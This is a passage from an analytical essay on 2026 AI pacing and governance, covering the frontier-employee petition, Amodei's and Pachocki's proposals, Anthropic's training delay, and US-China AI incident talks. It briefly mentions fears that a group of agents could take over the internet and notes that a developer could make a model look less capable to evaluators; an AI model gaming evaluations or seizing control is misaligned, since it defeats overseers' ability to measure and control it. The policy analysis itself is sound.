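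A petition called Pacing the Frontier appeared a week later with signatures from 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, according to the blogger Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

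The petition committed nobody to anything. The blogger Zvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked for the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now. That probably made it easier to sign, since people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that the option would be useful. The Institute for Progress (IFP) objected that the request was so general that it could cover many different policies, and that the petition did not justify its claims about the danger.

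### Amodei's three steps and Beijing's answer

Amodei went further in September, giving two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought even one or two extra years of safety work, before models became that capable, could greatly reduce the danger.

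His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and asked governments to require it of others.
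2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because competition law may stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

The first step in Amodei's plan was unconditional, and the other two depended on other people. The order was sensible in one respect, because evaluators inside the companies would produce some of the evidence that a later agreement would need. But China came last, and Amodei also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from it in the meantime, so he was asking China for restraint without offering a concession.

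China's commerce ministry responded to Amodei's essay within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The state newspaper Global Times then quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology industry commentator, said Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while admitting that pacing would eventually need Chinese cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

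These complaints concern chips, computing power and commercial rivalry more than pacing itself. They don't show how Beijing would respond to a proposal for equal testing or waiting periods that did not come with tighter chip controls. Nobody in the US government has publicly made such a proposal.

### What Anthropic did without waiting

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposed American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Anthropic had also acted on its own, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*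 (Lotz, 2026), the company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic accepts 14 days on its own, less than a quarter of what it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. The difference roughly measures how much the company thinks it would lose by acting alone, although Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen them. These competitors are mainly American. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

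In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. A verified Chinese pause would address only the first of these. If the other two are enough by themselves, Anthropic would not join a long pause even if every rival did. That is hard to reconcile with the June statement, unless the company would accept a short pause but not an indefinite one.

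Zvi asked Amodei to settle this by saying whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined, and he suspects Amodei's answer is no. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but Zvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this. He adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made the same commitment on evaluators, has given them fully employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If American companies are reluctant to show their methods to evaluators they chose, they will be more reluctant to show them to inspectors sent by Beijing.

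### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

On September 6, Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns until laboratories shared safety standards. He thought people could steer AI research towards better monitoring or coordinate to slow it down, and recommended combining the two, according to TechRadar's *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*. Later that month, OpenAI dropped plans to release a successor to its GPT-6 Astra model after the successor did worse on safety tests, the Wall Street Journal reported.

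In an essay on November 22, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to exceed a set level of capability until they could better understand and monitor AI. Altman endorsed the idea and called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or a starting date.

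Pachocki would define the limit partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. Perplexity is e^*L*, where *L* is the average of −ln *p* over a long text and *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, *L* was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If those figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities, which he cannot predict, may appear when *L* reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.

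A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute cap because it would account for better methods, which let developers train more capable models with the same compute each year. But Exame points out that laboratories use different data, and that later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after the first stage. Pachocki therefore wants several measures and common standards for evaluation.

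A developer close to the limit would want its model to look worse than it is, unlike on an ordinary AI test. It could cheat by leaving the kind of text the test uses out of the training data, so the examiners would need to keep their test text secret and choose a wide range of it.

A common ceiling, like an identical compute cap, would stop the leading developer first. OpenAI and its American rivals might accept that among themselves, but a legislator who wants to keep the US lead over China would like it less, even if Chinese companies signed.

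### Promises that may never fall due

In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared a promise by OpenAI to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, and to carry on as usual until then. The post acknowledged that changing course later makes more sense for AI, which may become dangerous only at some specific point. But a company that decides for itself when AI has reached that point may keep concluding that it hasn't.

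Anthropic's June statement has the opposite weakness. Others decide whether its condition is met, and a single rival can keep it from being met. Anthropic could then go on racing without breaking its word. The newsletter Tech Trenches made this point when it dismissed a similar offer by the company.

A conditional pledge is more convincing if whoever makes it gives something up before it falls due. A company could name the trigger in advance and say who will decide whether it has been met, or fund the development of the missing verification. It could also do part of what it promises now. In Aklin and colleagues' experiments, governments' ambitious pledges won more support when only the last part was conditional. Anthropic has done some of this with its evaluators and its 14-day wait, and it has promised research on verification, but it has not named a trigger for the pause.

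| Offer | Who would have to act | Condition | Who would check | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause, June | Anthropic | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same | Nobody yet | No immediate response from rivals |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic | None | The evaluators | OpenAI made the same commitment |
| Coordination among democracies, then with China, September | Companies, then governments | Others agree | Undecided | Beijing condemned the plan |
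| Six-week delay and 14-day wait, November | Anthropic | None | The evaluators could | No rival is known to have matched them |
| Pachocki's common limit, November | All frontier developers | The industry agrees on a limit | Undecided | Altman endorsed it |

The unconditional promises in this table are modest and already under way. The more ambitious ones all depend on what another party does, and nobody has had to keep them yet.

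### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments began by refusing to restrain AI. A few weeks before Xi visited Washington in September, Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Three days before the summit he sounded slightly more flexible, writing that the government "will rein things in if we have to", according to The Independent News' *Trump-Xi talks go beyond trade* (2026), citing CNBC. But he also wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xi, by contrast, said publicly that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

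If Trump described China's position correctly, the two governments had a kind of reciprocity in which neither asked the other to slow down. Each could then tell its own critics that the other was not slowing down either.

The September 24 summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet, and CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Beijing did not immediately comment on it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would count or what each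 side would have to tell the other.

The same fact sheet was much more exact about trade, where each country would give more favourable tariff treatment to $30 billion of the other's goods. The officials who prepared the summit evidently knew how to write a specific reciprocal commitment but did not write one on AI.

Bessent added the exchange of testing methods to these plans in a speech on November 10, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. He said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences. Reuters also reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

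At the meeting in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, the two governments also reached an understanding that humans would stay involved in major military decisions. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it does not affect how companies train models.

The arrangements on this list largely avoid the competitiveness objection. Warning another government about an accident does not shorten the American lead, and neither does discussing test methods if officials leave out the sensitive parts. None of the arrangements needs a vote in Congress or an inspector in a data centre, whereas limits on training, which Trump refused, would need both. They therefore fall inside almost any win-set, which helps explain why the governments could agree on them so quickly.

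Channels for reporting AI incidents could still lead to further commitments. If the rivalry is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, a record of honest warnings would make each government more willing to hold back. But honesty may put a government at a disadvantage, because reporting an accident also reveals something about what its developers can do and how badly they control it. The channels will be most informative if one side reports an incident that the other could not have discovered.

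### Has any blocked measure moved?

Several American safety measures advanced in 2026, but most of them did so before the September summit.

In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that put beating China first. The executive order on voluntary review followed on June 2. Later that month the department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security. Anthropic suspended the models entirely for several weeks to comply, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation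 framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by August the White House had a framework for vetting models before release but had shared its contents only with a select group of companies.

The US government thus held back its own leading companies for weeks without any promise from China. Fear of losing the lead did not prevent this, perhaps because keeping a powerful model from foreigners seems to protect that lead. The companies could also continue training. Even so, the episode weakens the claim that the United States cannot tolerate a delay of a month or two before release.

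On September 29, after the summit, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

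The accord's timing suggests a link to China, but little else does. The companies are responsible for these steps whether or not a government requires them, and their commitment does not depend on Chinese companies doing the same. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump spoke at the signing of a race with a winner and a loser. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are a more likely cause of the accord. It contains no waiting period and no ceiling on training, but it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the controls into law.

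The midterm elections in November may matter more than either summit. Democrats made gains in both the House and the Senate, and some legislators are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. A new majority changes who has to approve a measure, which can enlarge the win-set (the range of international agreements that could win domestic approval) even if nothing changes abroad.

There is no good evidence that a Chinese promise has helped any stalled AI measure advance in Washington. There is also no evidence that a serious promise would fail to do so, because China has not publicly offered to limit training if the United States does. Testing and audits made some progress in 2026 without reciprocity, but the year's events do not show how a matching Chinese limit would affect the prospects of a waiting period or a compute cap.

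### Wait for a crisis or prepare for one

Governments have gone no further than a hotline, which fits Anton Leicht's argument in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025). He argued that agreements made before advanced AI does serious harm are nearly impossible, because no major power has enough to gain from terms the others could accept. The United States builds most frontier models, so it could use its own laws if it wanted safer ones. Middle powers have little leverage. Verification would give outsiders access to secrets that both the United States and China increasingly guard.

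Leicht also thinks diplomacy is too slow. Governments keep changing their minds about what AI is and how much it matters, and each time they reopen what their officials have settled. His example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on a minor subject. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists, revised the act's structure and nearly let it fail.

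He expects leaders to make narrow deals in a hurry after alarming events. The Washington Naval Treaty came four years after the First World War, once Britain could no longer afford the naval race and America had little need for more ships. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with one danger from one country, and even that did not last. He recommends that researchers write short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt quickly during a crisis.

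The events of 2026 fit this quite well, since the channel is narrow and bilateral and came two months after the Hugging Face incident. But Leicht also thought it increasingly unlikely that a "wake-up call" would change governments' attitudes, and Mythos Preview and the July incident seem to have changed attitudes in Washington. It is also unclear whether the July incident counts as a crisis. Nobody was hurt and it did not involve the two governments, so the channel could equally count as a small preventive agreement of the kind he considered nearly impossible.

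His point about American law also weakens the competitiveness objection. If Washington could get most of what it wants through its own institutions, it needs domestic political will more than a foreign promise. That is plausible for testing, but less so for a long limit on training, which would do little good if Chinese developers continued past it.

IFP accepts much of Leicht's pessimism about timing but draws a different conclusion. It would not slow AI research now, but it wants governments to specify which kinds of automated research would be dangerous and, if companies cross those thresholds, to shift computing power and staff to safety work and to putting existing AI to use. This is an if-then commitment like Anthropic's, but it depends on what AI can do rather than on what a rival agrees to.

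Six of IFP's 23 recommendations concern verification. CAISI would lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes, provide test hardware, run prize competitions and organise the construction of one data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. Two federal research agencies would fund longer-term work, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their consent. IFP separately proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year.

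None of this restrains an American developer, so a legislator who fears China has little reason to vote against it. Working verification could also change her later votes, because it is one of the few things that could lower her estimate of the risk of cheating. In the hypothetical legislature, she supported an agreement only if she put that risk below 43 percent. Leicht would reply that engineers have already made progress on verification tools while governments remain too suspicious to use them. But that suspicion should be easier to overcome with equipment both sides have tested than with a proposal on paper.

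IFP argues for starting now because dangerous capabilities could spread quickly. It puts the American lead at about eight months and warns that theft of a model's parameters could erase it. It also cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability may fall by a factor of ten or more each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in two years, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. Inspectors would then have far more data centres to watch, so an agreement that governments could verify today might be much harder to verify if they waited for a crisis before pursuing it.

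IFP's proposal has the same weakness as Amodei's. It combines cooperation with tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which are meant to extend the US lead and give Washington more leverage. Beijing has already denounced that combination once. Chinese opposition would rule out a jointly tested system, though not the monitoring that needs no Chinese consent.

IFP suggests that the US and China use their dialogue to draft common guidelines for automated AI research and discuss which verification tools they would trust. Companies from both countries signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, which is a small precedent. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump says that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but as of December 5 neither government had announced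 a proposal on training limits for their meeting.
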